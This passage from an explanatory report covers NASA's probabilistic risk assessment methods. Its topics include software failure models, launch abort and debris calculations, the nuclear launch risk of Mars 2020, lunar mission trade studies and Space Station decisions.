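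Some models estimate software's overall failure rate from testing. Norman Schneidewind's model assumes that the rate at which testers find errors falls exponentially as they remove them, and it extends that curve to the flight. Stamatelatos and colleagues call such models "black-box" because they leave out what the software is doing. A thousand more hours of routine testing may make the projected failure rate very low without showing how the software would behave in a rare emergency.

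They prefer a conditional approach, which asks how likely each triggering condition is and whether the code will handle it:

Pr(software failure) = Σ Pr(Cₖ) × Pr(F | Cₖ)

Cₖ is one possible condition, and Pr(F | Cₖ) is the probability that the software fails if that condition occurs. The sum only needs to include conditions that the engineers could not test fully.

In one example, a satellite has three gyroscopes that measure which way it is pointing. Its software normally needs two of them. If two fail, the software has to switch to a contingency mode that combines the last gyroscope with a less precise star tracker. Engineers have tested the normal mode on the real system but the contingency mode only in simulation, so for the contingency mode the analysts multiply the failure probability from testing by an adjustment factor. Experts would choose this factor, and the example uses 15 from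 a possible range of 10 to 50. For a condition that the designers never considered, the suggested failure probability is between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that testing gives both modes a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and that the satellite needs the contingency mode on one mission in 100. The normal mode then contributes about 1.0E-5 to the risk, and the contingency mode contributes 0.01 × 15 × 0.00001, or 1.5E-6. An unforeseen condition that also occurs on one mission in 100 would contribute at least 0.005, hundreds of times more than the two modes combined. Analysts can use the conditional approach to see where the danger is likely to be, but not to estimate the probability of a condition that nobody has thought of.

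Analysts can search for some of these conditions systematically. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a tool that traces how a program and its hardware interact over time. In a tank controller, it finds a programming error that closes the wrong valve. The error makes the tank overflow only if the fluid level is already very high and another valve has failed, a combination that ordinary tests might easily miss.

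Siriwardana teaches a much simpler method in slides from 2025. Analysts treat a software failure that would lose the mission as a single-point failure instead of building a fault tree for software, and they may spread the software risk evenly over all active lines of code. This gives the model a figure, but a line that runs in every flight gets the same share as one that runs only in a rare emergency. Siriwardana writes on the same slide that most software failures happen when a system enters conditions that its designers did not anticipate or understand well, and a line count gives no information about those conditions.

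### Spacecraft that software destroyed

Stamatelatos and colleagues wrote in 2002 that most assessments treated software risk as negligible or as part of the hardware's failure rate. They cited five recent losses as evidence against this practice.

| Mission | Date | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, first flight | June 1996 | Guidance software from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's faster motion. |
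| Delta III, first flight | August 1998 | Wrong assumptions in the control software overworked the steering actuators, which ran out of hydraulic fluid. |
| Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage | April 1999 | Someone had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, so the engine burn was too short. |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | September 1999 | A navigation parameter was in the wrong units, and the spacecraft entered the atmosphere too steeply. |
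| Mars Polar Lander | December 1999 | A sensor probably registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as touchdown, and the software shut off the engines. |

In these accounts of the five losses, the code did what its designers had specified, but the specification or the data were wrong, so an analyst who counted only coding errors would miss all five. Stamatelatos and colleagues do not regard the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a true software error, because the fault lay in choosing one unreliable signal as proof of landing.

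A later and larger collection, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, has similar findings. It classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. A NASA bulletin from September 2023 reports that software in these incidents was much more likely to produce wrong output than to stop working, and that rebooting did not usually solve the problem. In 40% of cases, the error was missing code, which a risk estimate based on the number of lines in a program cannot account for.

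These collections can help engineers decide what to test, but they do not give a failure probability because they leave out the flights on which the software worked. The causes are also hard to establish. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, found that several official accident reports blamed software but never investigated how it was developed.

NASA did estimate the risk from software for the Shuttle. Orr (2015), in an analysis of errors in the Shuttle's main flight software that had endangered crews, cites a retrospective estimate for the first flight. The estimate gave a 1 in 600 chance that a software error during ascent would destroy the vehicle and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. The estimated risk of losing the vehicle and crew from all causes was 1 in 12, so software accounted for about 2% of it.

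### Autonomous and learning-based software

Both of NASA's approaches become harder to apply as software makes more decisions. Counting lines of code works especially badly for programs that learn their behaviour from data, such as neural networks, because a short program can run a very large network whose behaviour depends mostly on numerical values set during training. Siriwardana's line-counting rule does not distinguish such programs from conventional ones.

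The conditional approach could still work in principle for a learned system, because an analyst can ask how likely a situation is and how often the system handles it correctly. For a conventional program, engineers can use the written specification to list the conditions it should handle. But a learned system may respond differently to two images that look alike to an engineer, so it is much harder to decide which conditions count as tested.

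Autonomy also moves risk from one part of the model to another. If software made the Cassini officer's decision, it could respond faster and might eliminate most of the 0.38 probability of acting too late. The analysts would then need to estimate how often the software would miss a real malfunction and how often it would destroy a healthy rocket.

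## What are the consequences, and how are they calculated?

An assessment's end states depend on the decision it has to support. For example, if a rocket fails over the Atlantic and drops a plutonium-powered Mars rover into deep water, the mission's scientists lose everything, but an analyst estimating how many people the plutonium might harm would find that few launch failures are less dangerous, because nobody lives there and the fuel barely dissolves. Boyer (2018) gives examples of end states from several industries: loss of crew or mission in spaceflight, loss of hydrocarbon containment at an oil well, and core damage in a reactor.

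Each end state also needs a precise definition. For a hypothetical lunar base, Stamatelatos and colleagues count any scenario that injures or kills crew members as loss of crew, and any early end to the science program as loss of mission. A broken wrist would therefore count as loss of crew, though it would not under NASA's usual definition, which requires death or permanently disabling injury. Studies of the risk to the public must likewise define "casualty". According to *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, US launch studies count injuries of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

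Analysts often have to calculate the physical effects of a failure to tell which end state it leads to. If a spacecraft's life-support system breaks down in orbit, the crew still have the air in the cabin. In *Cabin Environment Physics Risk Model*, Mattenberger and Mathias calculate how long it takes for that air to become dangerous. If the crew can return to Earth before then, they survive, so labelling every such breakdown "loss of crew" would overstate the risk.

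### Escaping from a failing rocket

A crewed rocket may carry a launch abort system, a set of motors that pull the capsule away if the rocket fails. The crew die only if the rocket fails and the abort fails too:

Pr(loss of crew) = Σ Pr(failure i) × Pr(abort fails | failure i)

The sum covers every kind of launch failure. In *Simulation Assisted Risk Assessment Applied to Launch Vehicle Conceptual Design*, Mathias, Go and colleagues apply this approach to a crew rocket that NASA was designing in the 2000s. They group failures into "bins" by the danger each poses to the capsule, and follow each bin over time.

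For example, an upper-stage engine may burst and break open the stage around it. The hydrogen fuel then escapes, mixes with oxygen and explodes. The **warning time** is the time from when the sensors detect the trouble to when the explosion threatens the capsule. The abort motors have to fire and carry the capsule clear in that time. Afterwards the capsule must turn the right way and open its parachutes, and a recovery team has to reach the crew.

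One second makes a large difference to how far a crew capsule gets from its rocket during an abort. Safety charts from 2009, posted by the website SpaceRef, assume an abort motor that accelerates NASA's Orion capsule at 10 g for two seconds. If the rocket is coasting and drag is ignored, the capsule is about 50 metres away after one second and nearly 200 metres away after two.

Mathias and colleagues model three dangers:

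- **Blast.** They simulate the pressure wave as it catches up with the capsule, then use a structural model to find which combinations of peak pressure and duration would break it. The analysts behind the 2009 charts used a single limit of 1,440 pounds per square foot, or about 0.7 atmospheres.
- **Debris.** They calculate the paths of the fragments and of the capsule, and count any strike as a loss of crew.
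- **Fireball.** If the rocket fails near the pad, its full load of fuel can burn close to the ground, and the heat may damage the parachutes.

Altitude affects these dangers differently. The capsule stays among the debris longer after an explosion 200 seconds into the flight than after one at 100 seconds, mainly because drag slows the fragments less. The fireball matters only near the ground, and for this rocket it added little to the risk.

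As analysts do when screening human errors, the team starts with pessimistic assumptions and refines only those that dominate the result. The other dangers keep their pessimistic values, so the total mixes realistic estimates with exaggerated ones. This does little harm if the unrefined dangers are small.

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Launch failure | Probability per launch | Chance that the abort fails | Probability of loss of crew |
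|---|---|---|---|
| Engine shuts down without exploding | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Rocket goes out of control | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Rocket explodes | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.0008 |
| **Total** | **0.010** | **0.12** | **0.0012** |

The rocket fails on 1 launch in 100, and the crew die on about 1 launch in 830. Explosions account for a fifth of the failures but two-thirds of the risk to the crew.

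Suppose the 0.40 probability that an abort fails after an explosion depends on warning time. Sensors give enough warning in 60% of explosions, and the abort then fails 10% of the time. Without enough warning, it fails 85% of the time. The average is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.40. If better sensors gave enough warning in 90% of explosions, the average would fall to 0.175 and the total risk to the crew to 0.00075.

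But more sensitive sensors may also abort the flight of a healthy rocket. If they did this once in 1,000 launches, and 2% of those aborts killed the crew, the total probability of losing the crew would be 0.00077, or about 1 in 1,300. The crew would still be much safer, while the probability of losing the mission would rise from 1.0% to 1.1%. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the problem would reduce false alarms, but it would use up warning time. In *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, Hanson, Hill and Beard look for abort signals in data that the guidance system already collects. They note that in a large fraction of possible failures, the crew can escape only if detection and action are fast.

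### When one failure sets off another

The chance that a burst engine destroys the rest of the rocket matters as much as the chance that the engine bursts. In the 2009 charts, the analysts used a single figure for this, an assumed 75% chance that an uncontained failure in the first stage would spread to the upper stage. For a design based on the Shuttle, SpaceRef's companion charts give a 40% chance that an uncontained booster failure would spread to the fuel tank.

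Mathias and Motiwala, in *Simulation of Liquid Rocket Engine Failure Propagation Using Self-Evolving Scenarios*, tried to calculate such a number. They modelled an engine compartment with four engines and four high-pressure helium tanks. In each run they broke one part of one engine, sent its fragments in random directions and checked what the fragments hit. A part that broke could then throw out its own fragments. They counted the loss of a second engine as loss of mission, and a burst helium tank as loss of crew.

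Mathias and Motiwala ran 1,000 trials for each of three starting failures. When the hydrogen pump broke first, almost 90% of the trials produced a sequence of events that occurred in no other trial. They conclude that an analyst who listed the sequences in advance could miss much of the risk.

That is a good reason to simulate, although more trials would produce more repeats, and a thousand different sequences can still lead to the same few end states. They acknowledge that their failure probabilities are much too high because they treated every strike as a failure. Go, Lawrence and Levine later added ricochets and the drag on fragments in *An Enhanced Model for Evaluating Failure Propagation in Launch Vehicle Engine Sections* (2022).

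### Impacts in orbit

Small meteoroids and pieces of old spacecraft can hit a vehicle at any point in its mission, and NASA estimates that they are the top risk for the Artemis Moon missions. In low Earth orbit the average impact speed is about 10 km per second. At that speed an aluminium particle 1.3 mm across has as much energy as a .22-calibre rifle bullet.

Stamatelatos and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

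Pr(loss of mission) = Pr(impact) × Pr(critical part hit | impact) × Pr(fatal damage | critical part hit)

The probability of an impact is approximately

Pr(impact) ≈ (A / 4) × F × T

where A is the spacecraft's surface area, F is the number of particles that cross each square metre per year, and T is the mission's length in years. The area is divided by four because particles see only the spacecraft's silhouette. A sphere's surface, for instance, is four times the area of its outline. Analysts take the flux from computer models such as NASA's ORDEM and the European Space Agency's MASTER.

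For example, suppose a spacecraft has a surface of 100 m² and a silhouette of 25 m², the flux is 0.00004 particles per m² per year, and the mission lasts six months. The probability of an impact is 25 × 0.00004 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If critical parts fill 5 m² of the silhouette, one impact in five hits a critical part. If 30% of those hits get through the shielding and destroy the part, the probability of losing the mission is 0.0005 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

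Analysts estimate the last factor by comparing the particle's energy with the energy the shielding can absorb, using computer simulations or equations fitted to high-speed impact tests. The simple version assumes that any particle that gets through the shield destroys what lies behind it. A designer can reduce the risk by adding shielding or moving a critical part behind a less important one. The analyst has to use the same range of particle sizes throughout, because tiny particles are far more common than large ones, and including them raises the flux but lowers the share of impacts that do damage.

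The formula gives only a first estimate. It assumes that particles are equally likely to come from every direction. A detailed study can treat each side of the spacecraft separately, because ORDEM and MASTER also give the particles' directions and speeds. The formula also becomes inaccurate when impacts are frequent, just as the rate-times-time shortcut does when component failures are frequent.

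### Launching plutonium

The Mars 2020 rover carried 4.8 kg of plutonium dioxide, whose heat provides its electricity. The main danger to people is inhaling fine particles of it, which can cause cancer years later. Clayton, Wilkes and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Assessment 2019 Update for the Mars 2020 Mission*, estimated the risk for the Department of Energy before the launch. They express it as

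R = P(accident) × P(release | accident) × Q × c

where Q is the average amount released, in curies, and c is the average harm per curie.

An accident had a probability of 1 in 80, and 8.4% of accidents would release plutonium, so the probability of a release was about 1 in 960. The average release would be 979 curies, less than 2% of the 59,000 on board. Clayton and colleagues then simulated how wind would carry the particles, how much people would inhale or eat, and how many would die of cancer over the next 50 years. They assumed that even the smallest dose carries some risk and that nobody took protective measures. The average release would cause 0.47 deaths, and multiplying that by the probability of a release gives 0.00049 expected deaths per launch.

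| Phase | Probability of an accident | Chance of a release, given an accident | Average deaths, given a release | Expected deaths per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1.04E-4 | 60% | 0.20 | 1.2E-5 |
| Early launch | 1.71E-3 | 52% | 0.52 | 4.7E-4 |
| Late launch | 2.52E-3 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 4.3E-8 |
| Before reaching orbit | 6.82E-3 | 0.1% | 0.32 | 2.4E-6 |
| In orbit | 1.21E-3 | 5% | 0.14 | 9.1E-6 |
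| After leaving orbit | 1.43E-4 | 6% | 0.07 | 5.8E-7 |
| **Whole mission** | **1.25E-2** | **8.4%** | **0.47** | **4.9E-4** |

More than half of the accidents would happen just before the spacecraft reached orbit, but these contribute only 0.5% of the expected deaths because most would end in the ocean. Early launch accounts for 14% of the accidents and 95% of the expected deaths. During this phase, the spacecraft could hit steel or concrete near the pad, and burning pieces of the solid boosters could land beside it. The boosters' propellant burns at up to 2,827 °C for as long as 250 seconds. The iridium shells around the plutonium fuel melt at 2,443 °C, and some of the plutonium fuel could turn to vapour.

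About 80% of the expected deaths come from accidents in which the rocket's destruct system blows it up at low altitude. The system still protects people, because the average accident would cause about 5.4 deaths instead of 0.25 if the whole rocket hit the ground intact. The system makes intact impacts so unlikely that they add little to the total.

The estimated probability of an accident was half that in an earlier assessment from 2014, but the average plutonium release was 63 times larger and the expected number of deaths rose by a factor of 17. Clayton and colleagues had revised their models of fires, impacts and plutonium release, using new safety tests, reviewers' recommendations and lessons from the explosion of an Antares rocket in 2014.

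The 2014 assessment had described its risk estimates as uncertain by a factor of 25. The new figure for deaths is within that range, but the figure for contaminated land rose by a factor of 98. In 2019 the 90% range for expected deaths ran from 0.00022 to 0.0012, a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, and most of that uncertainty came from the accident probabilities. This range is probably too narrow, since changes to the physical models had just changed the estimate by much more than that.

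The White House's *Presidential Memorandum on Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20), issued in August 2019, sets the approval rules. NASA's *NPR 8715.26* explains how the agency applies them. The memorandum sorts launches into three tiers by the amount of radioactive material and the probability of a harmful dose.

According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions*, a mission is at least Tier II if it carries more than 100,000 times a reference quantity of radioactive material set in international transport rules. It is also at least Tier II if the probability of an accident that gives someone a radiation dose of 5 to 25 rem, which CSIS compares to 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans, is at least 1 in a million. That probability was about 12 in a million for Mars 2020. Tier III missions require presidential authorization,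 which the director of the White House science office can give for civilian missions. The American Institute of Physics reports that reactors fall into at least Tier II and that highly enriched uranium puts a mission in Tier III.

Planners need a rough estimate of the consequences long before the full analysis is ready. *A Methodology and Demonstration for Preliminary Tier Determination Analyses* (Clayton, 2024) describes a simpler calculation for choosing the tier. Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, uses the same type of generator as Mars 2020. Idaho National Laboratory's *Radiological Consequence Evaluation for Dragonfly Mission* (2021) started from the Mars 2020 results and compared them with a simpler dose calculation.

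### Reading an exceedance curve

The number of deaths per release varies widely around the average of 0.47. If the destruct system fires at low altitude and plutonium escapes, the average is also 0.47 deaths, but 1 release in 100 would cause more than six. An **exceedance curve** shows this variation by plotting the probability that harm will reach or exceed each level. It is the descending "risk curve" that Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

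Stamatelatos and colleagues build one from seven end states:

| Expected deaths in this end state | Frequency of this end state | Frequency of this much harm or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

(The guide prints 0.30 in the first row, but the frequencies add up to 0.35.) The height of the curve above each level of harm on the horizontal axis is the frequency of accidents expected to do at least that much harm. Accidents with an expected toll of at least one death have a frequency of about 1 in 1,000, and those with an expected toll of at least three are more than 30 times rarer.

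Analysts usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. A small gap between two curves can therefore mean a tenfold difference in probability.

A single curve shows only chance variation. To show uncertainty from lack of knowledge as well, analysts draw several curves, typically for the 5th percentile, the mean and the 95th percentile. At any level of harm, the analysts are 95% confident that the true frequency is on or below the top curve. Reading the curves horizontally gives the range of harm at a fixed frequency.

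Clayton and colleagues give three points on such a set of curves for Mars 2020, for the highest dose any one person would receive. The guidelines are the limits in NSPM-20.

| Dose | Guideline | Mean probability of a higher dose | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 rem | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 213,000 to 1 in 21,000 |
| 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 3.8 million to 1 in 272,000 |

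The range widens as the dose increases. The top of the range is about 6 times the bottom for 0.025 rem and 14 times for 25 rem. Large doses require a rarer combination of events, which the analysts know less about.

All three ranges lie below the guidelines. The margin is smallest at 5 rem, where the top of the range is about half the limit. Clayton and colleagues think their probabilities may be too high, because they include workers and spectators and assume that nobody takes shelter. Still, the model's estimate of the average highest dose after a release had risen 19-fold in five years, so a factor of two is a thin margin.

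## What is the assessment used for before a system is built, and after?

NASA's analysts can start a PRA while a spacecraft exists only as drawings, and they revise it for as long as the spacecraft flies. Early on, they use it to compare designs and check how much risk each system contributes. Later, they replace failure rates from other sources with the spacecraft's own record, and managers use the results to judge upgrades, maintenance, flight rules and launches. In its first formal requirement on the method, NPR 8705.5, NASA (2004) told analysts to model a new system as designed and an existing one as built and operated.

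NASA also called it a common misconception that a PRA is impossible or useless when data are scarce. It argued that a systematic search for failures helps most where engineers are least certain, and that nobody would need a PRA if they had all the information. It added that comparisons between risks are more useful than their absolute values in every phase of a system's life.

### Choosing a route to the Moon

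In 2005, NASA's Exploration Systems Architecture Study compared routes, rockets and engines for returning astronauts to the Moon after the Shuttle's retirement. According to *Risk and Reliability*, a chapter of the study's report, the risk analysts worked alongside the designers instead of waiting for a finished design. They began with placeholder values from experts and built more detailed models with each design cycle, but only where the detail could affect the choice.

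They compared three kinds of route:

- The capsule and the lander fly to the Moon separately and dock in lunar orbit.
- The capsule and the lander dock in Earth orbit and fly to the Moon together.
- The capsule goes all the way to the Moon's surface and returns to Earth directly.

The analysts favoured docking in Earth orbit, partly because the crew would have a second cabin on the way out. If the capsule failed, they could shelter in the lander, as the Apollo 13 crew did. An engine failure during docking would also leave them near Earth, whereas in lunar orbit it would strand them. The direct route avoided a docking on the way back, but it needed a third launch or more powerful engines, gave the crew only one cabin, and had a higher overall risk.

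NASA then had to decide how to launch everything. A single very large rocket gave the lowest chance of losing the mission because it required one fewer launch and one fewer docking, but the crew would have to ride on a bigger, more complex vehicle. NASA chose to launch the crew on a small rocket, made from one Shuttle booster and an upper stage with one Shuttle main engine, and the lander on a separate heavy rocket. This option had the lowest estimated chance of losing the crew and about the same chance of losing the mission as the single rocket.

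For each phase, the analysts estimated the chance of a failure that would end the mission and the share of such failures that would kill the crew. Multiplying the two gives the risk to the crew.

| Phase | Loss of mission | Share that is fatal | Loss of crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew launch | 0.22% | 23% | 0.05% |
| Trip to the Moon | 1.00% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Lunar landing | 1.00% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Four days on the surface | 0.47% | 82% | 0.39% |
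| Ascent from the Moon | 0.05% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Docking after ascent | 0.26% | 100% | 0.26% |
| Engine burn towards Earth | 0.25% | 100% | 0.25% |
| Return trip | 0.58% | 53% | 0.31% |
| Entry and landing on Earth | 0.04% | 100% | 0.04% |
| All other phases | 1.99% | 2% | 0.03% |
| **Total** | **5.86%** | **27%** | **1.56%** |

The trip out and the lunar landing are the phases most likely to end the mission, but the crew can usually turn back from them. The launch accounts for 3% of the risk to the crew, and about 83% comes after the landing, when they depend on systems that have no independent backup.

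The total risk to the crew is about 1 in 64, but elsewhere in the chapter NASA gives 1 in 55 for what it describes as the same mission. The two sets of figures differ only in the three phases that use methane engines. The heading above the 1 in 55 figures refers to engines with propellant pumps, which NASA had rejected as less reliable than engines fed by tank pressure alone. So 1 in 64 is probably the risk for the design NASA preferred, and 1 in 55 the risk for the version with pumps.

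### How far to trust the comparison

The 1% for the lunar landing was a placeholder that the analysts meant to be cautious. It makes up about 6% of the total risk to the crew, but they used the same value for every route, so it could not affect the ranking. They also left moonwalks out of all the estimates. Errors like these don't change a comparison if they affect every option equally, but they still make the total inaccurate.

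The ranking depended more on the estimates for docking, because some routes needed more dockings than others. For the final approach of one spacecraft to another, the analysts calculated a failure probability of about 1 in 20,000, nearly all of it from pilot error. They had no data on that error, so they used the Shuttle program's estimate for a crew misflying the turn before landing. They then added a 1 in 400 chance that the other spacecraft would be unstable, a judgement based on past incidents and 50 times the probability they had calculated. Boyer warns that when parts of a PRA use different methods, critics can challenge the ranking as well as the total.

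After estimating the risk from radiation, the study's designers removed more than 1,000 kg of shielding from the capsule. Together with the reductions that followed elsewhere in the design, this made the capsule 2.4 tonnes lighter and cut the mass sent to the Moon by 3.7 tonnes. The crew could then launch on the small rocket without needing the less reliable pump-fed engine to leave the Moon. The shielding would have protected the crew from radiation, but its weight would have pushed the designers towards choices that increased other risks. A designer looking at the capsule alone would have had no reason to consider removing it. The decision does, however, depend on the accuracy of the radiation estimate.

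NASA considered cost as well as risk. NASA's *Cost*, another chapter of the report, states that the final design resulted "in large part" from choices based on cost. Rockets derived from the Shuttle were cheaper to develop and fly than the main alternatives. NASA's *Launch Vehicles and Earth Departure Stages* lists schedule, safety and reliability as further advantages. Because the Shuttle-derived rockets were both cheaper and safer, the study does not show how much extra NASA would have paid for a safer rocket.

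### Dividing a risk budget

Once a program has chosen a design, it can set limits on the risk from each system and check the estimates against them as the design matures. Boyer gives an example with invented results:

| Outcome | Limit | Mean estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of crew from system 1 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss of crew from system 2 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 540 |
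| Loss of mission | 1 in 85 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 210 to 1 in 90 |
| Failure of an emergency function, such as a launch abort, when needed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 29 to 1 in 12 |

The two limits on loss of crew add up to about 1 in 395, and the two estimates add up to about 1 in 620. NASA compares the mean with the limit, so the first three rows pass and the fourth fails. But the top of the range for system 1 is well above its limit, so a manager might want more tests before relying on that result. The manager would also have to decide whether to improve the emergency function or make the emergency itself less likely.

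A PRA can also show that a proposed improvement is not worth making. In another of Boyer's examples, engineers suggest a design change to prevent certain failures. These failures rank 54th in one part of the model, contributing less than 1% of the risk, and 234th in another, contributing less than 0.2%. The new equipment could also operate when it shouldn't, which would raise the chance of losing the mission without making the crew any safer. The two largest risks make up 20% of the total, and Boyer recommends spending the money on the top risks instead.

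### Once the hardware flies

A PRA goes out of date when engineers change the vehicle or the way they operate it. NASA therefore recommends a "living" PRA, which analysts update regularly with new data and design changes. In the 2004 requirement, "living" PRA can also mean a version of the model that runs fast enough to support decisions during operations.

According to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, managers first used the Shuttle's PRA to evaluate upgrades, which was why Goldin had ordered the tool in 1996. One candidate was an electric replacement for the hydrazine-fueled auxiliary power units. Later, managers also used it for decisions during flights and in flight readiness reviews, where they decide whether a vehicle is fit to launch. They also used it when deciding whether to schedule a Shuttle mission to the Hubble Space Telescope.

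Grant and Lutomski's *Applications of the International Space Station Probabilistic Risk Assessment Model* describes a model with three main end states: evacuation, loss of crew, and loss of both crew and station. Evacuation covers dangers that leave time to escape, even if only some of the crew leave. Analysts run the full model to estimate the probability of these outcomes, but most of their work is smaller studies of particular questions.

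Risk assessment changed where controllers park the Space Station's robotic arm. The arm rides on a transporter that moves along a rail outside the station. A cable supplies the transporter's power and unwinds from a reel as it moves. To reduce wear, controllers used to leave the transporter wherever it finished a job. At most stopping points, however, part of the cable was exposed to meteoroids and orbital debris. At one central point, the reel housing protected nearly all of it. Analysts found that debris was nearly 100 times more likely to damage the cable than the transporter's hardware was to fail, so managers changed the rule. The transporter now returns to the central point after each job.

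In 2009 NASA planned to put temporary sleeping quarters in the Station's Japanese laboratory. If both ventilation fans failed, carbon dioxide could build up around a sleeping astronaut, so an alarm would warn the occupant. But the alarm's cable had to run through an open hatch, and the crew would have to remove it before closing the hatch in a fire or a loss of pressure. The analysts found that, over six months, a failure of both fans was more likely than an emergency that required closing the hatch. Managers allowed the cable until the quarters moved to their permanent place.

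The cable study compared how likely the two emergencies were, but not how likely each was to kill someone. It assumed the cable would get in the way in any emergency that required a closed hatch, although the crew might well have had time to pull it out. That assumption made the cable look worse, so the case for allowing it was probably stronger than it appeared from the numbers. But an astronaut might wake up before the air became dangerous, which would weaken the case for the alarm.

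When a Japanese cargo ship approaches the Station, the crew must be able to order it to back away. They had a purpose-built control panel for this, which needed a cable through several hatches, but they could instead use a portable computer with a second one as backup. The panel was more reliable, but the crew needed the abort command only if something went wrong during a short part of the approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens on 1 approach in 500, that the panel fails 1 time in 10,000 and that both computers fail 1 time in 1,000. The chance of needing the command and not having it is then 1 in 5 million with the panel and 1 in 500,000 with the computers. The panel's risk is ten times lower, but both risks are tiny. Managers chose the computers for future missions, after further checks of their software and of the delay in sending commands.

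Grant and Lutomski write that the Station program's use of PRA had grown sharply since 2008 and credit this partly to quick answers and good communication with managers. All their examples are studies that supported a decision, so they do not show how often managers disregarded the results.

NASA's 2004 requirement also covers the end of a system's life, when a PRA can compare ways of dismantling or disposing of it.

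### Which projects need a PRA

The 2004 requirement set three levels of assessment. All three follow the same basic steps.

| Level | Outcomes covered | Scenarios covered | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scope | Every outcome that would defeat the safety or mission objectives | As complete a set as possible | Overall uncertainty and its most important sources |
| Limited scope | Only those that matter to a particular decision | Those needed to answer the question, with the same rigour | Sources that strongly affect the result |
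| Simplified | All outcomes of interest | Only the major contributors to risk | The strongest sources, with numbers where they affect a decision |

For example, a limited-scope study of a space telescope might examine in detail how the spacecraft could be lost but ignore the loss of a single instrument. A simplified study might cover both outcomes but include only the dozen or so most important causes.

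NASA required the full assessment for crewed missions, nuclear payloads, launch vehicles with a destruct system, the Mars program, including sample return, and missions with a narrow launch window. Other Earth and space science missions, technology demonstrations and cheaper projects could do a limited or simplified assessment, or none if the project chose. The project manager had to record the choice and the reasons in the risk management plan and brief a management committee while the project was still being planned. Disagreements about the level of assessment went to a higher committee.

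The 2004 edition was due to expire in July 2009. EverySpec's catalogue of NASA requirements, *NASA NPR PUBS*, lists a revised version, NPR 8705.5A, with "safety and mission success" in its title. NASA has since been working on a broader approach. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2024) report in *Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach* that the agency is developing a standard for assuring the safety and success of space flights. "Case-assured" means that a program has to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, and a PRA can supply part of that evidence. NASA (2025) published guidance on a framework for this kind of assurance.

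### Independent peer review

In 2004, NASA made an independent peer review mandatory for every full-scope PRA and recommended one for the others. The reviewers had to be recognised PRA experts who had not worked on the study and had no stake in it. Their main task was to check whether the methods, sources, judgements and assumptions suited the system and the purpose of the study.

A review at the end may come too late to change much. NASA therefore suggested that projects consider a "participatory" review, in which the reviewers meet the team regularly from an early stage and point out problems while they are still cheap to fix. It acknowledged that these reviewers may be less independent, since they may find it harder to criticise a model they helped to shape. A project could get both early feedback and an independent review by using one group during the work and another at the end, but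 it would have to pay for two reviews.

### Assumptions that outlast the design

For the 2005 lunar estimates, including the one for launching the crew, the analysts assumed that missions to the Space Station would already have proved the engines, so they used the reliability they expected of mature engines. The Shuttle's main engine had always started on the ground, but on the new rocket it would have to start in flight. The analysts gave it an initial reliability of only 70% and expected it to take five flights to reach 99.78%. They started the methane engine, a type that had never flown, at 80% and expected it to need 19 flights to mature.

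In the same study, the estimated chance of losing the crew fell from 1.9% on the capsule's first mission to the Station, planned for 2011, to about 0.05% per flight by 2015. If NASA had cancelled the Station missions and gone straight to the Moon, the lunar risk estimates would have been far too low, even with no change to the lunar design.

An assumption like this is easy to lose track of between design and flight. The people who made it may have moved to other jobs, and the number remains in a table long after the conditions it was based on have changed. *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight* (Mistry, 2026) argues that NASA should manage assumptions as formally as other safety matters. Mistry wrote the paper as an intern at Johnson Space Center, and NASA published it in June 2026. The paper covers Artemis, NASA's current Moon program, which depends on several companies, international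 partners and systems that are being developed at different speeds.

Mistry worries that people gradually come to treat provisional judgements as facts. Planners may assume that a lander will be ready by a certain date and then design other parts of the mission around that assumption. Engineers may treat one successful demonstration as proof that a system is ready for regular use, or a crew's safe return as proof that the next, harder mission is safe too. A system can also meet all its written requirements when the assumptions behind them are out of date. For example, a valve might pass every test at temperatures that no longer match the planned route.

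The paper follows assumptions through the choice of an overall design, the interpretation of test results, and the writing of mission rules and emergency plans. Mistry proposes that each assumption on which the crew's survival depends should have an owner, a standard of evidence, events that trigger a review, conditions for retiring it, and a way to raise concerns with senior managers. For the engine in the 2005 study, a record of these details might name the propulsion manager as owner and require five successful starts in flight. Any change to the engine, or the cancellation of a Station mission, would trigger a new calculation.

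According to Boyer, the NASA Advisory Council had already listed the lack of a formal record of key assumptions among the agency's project problems in 2009. A register of these assumptions would cost little compared with a spacecraft. It would also fit well with PRA, because analysts can change an assumption in the model and see how much the result changes. They could then focus on the assumptions that affect the result most.

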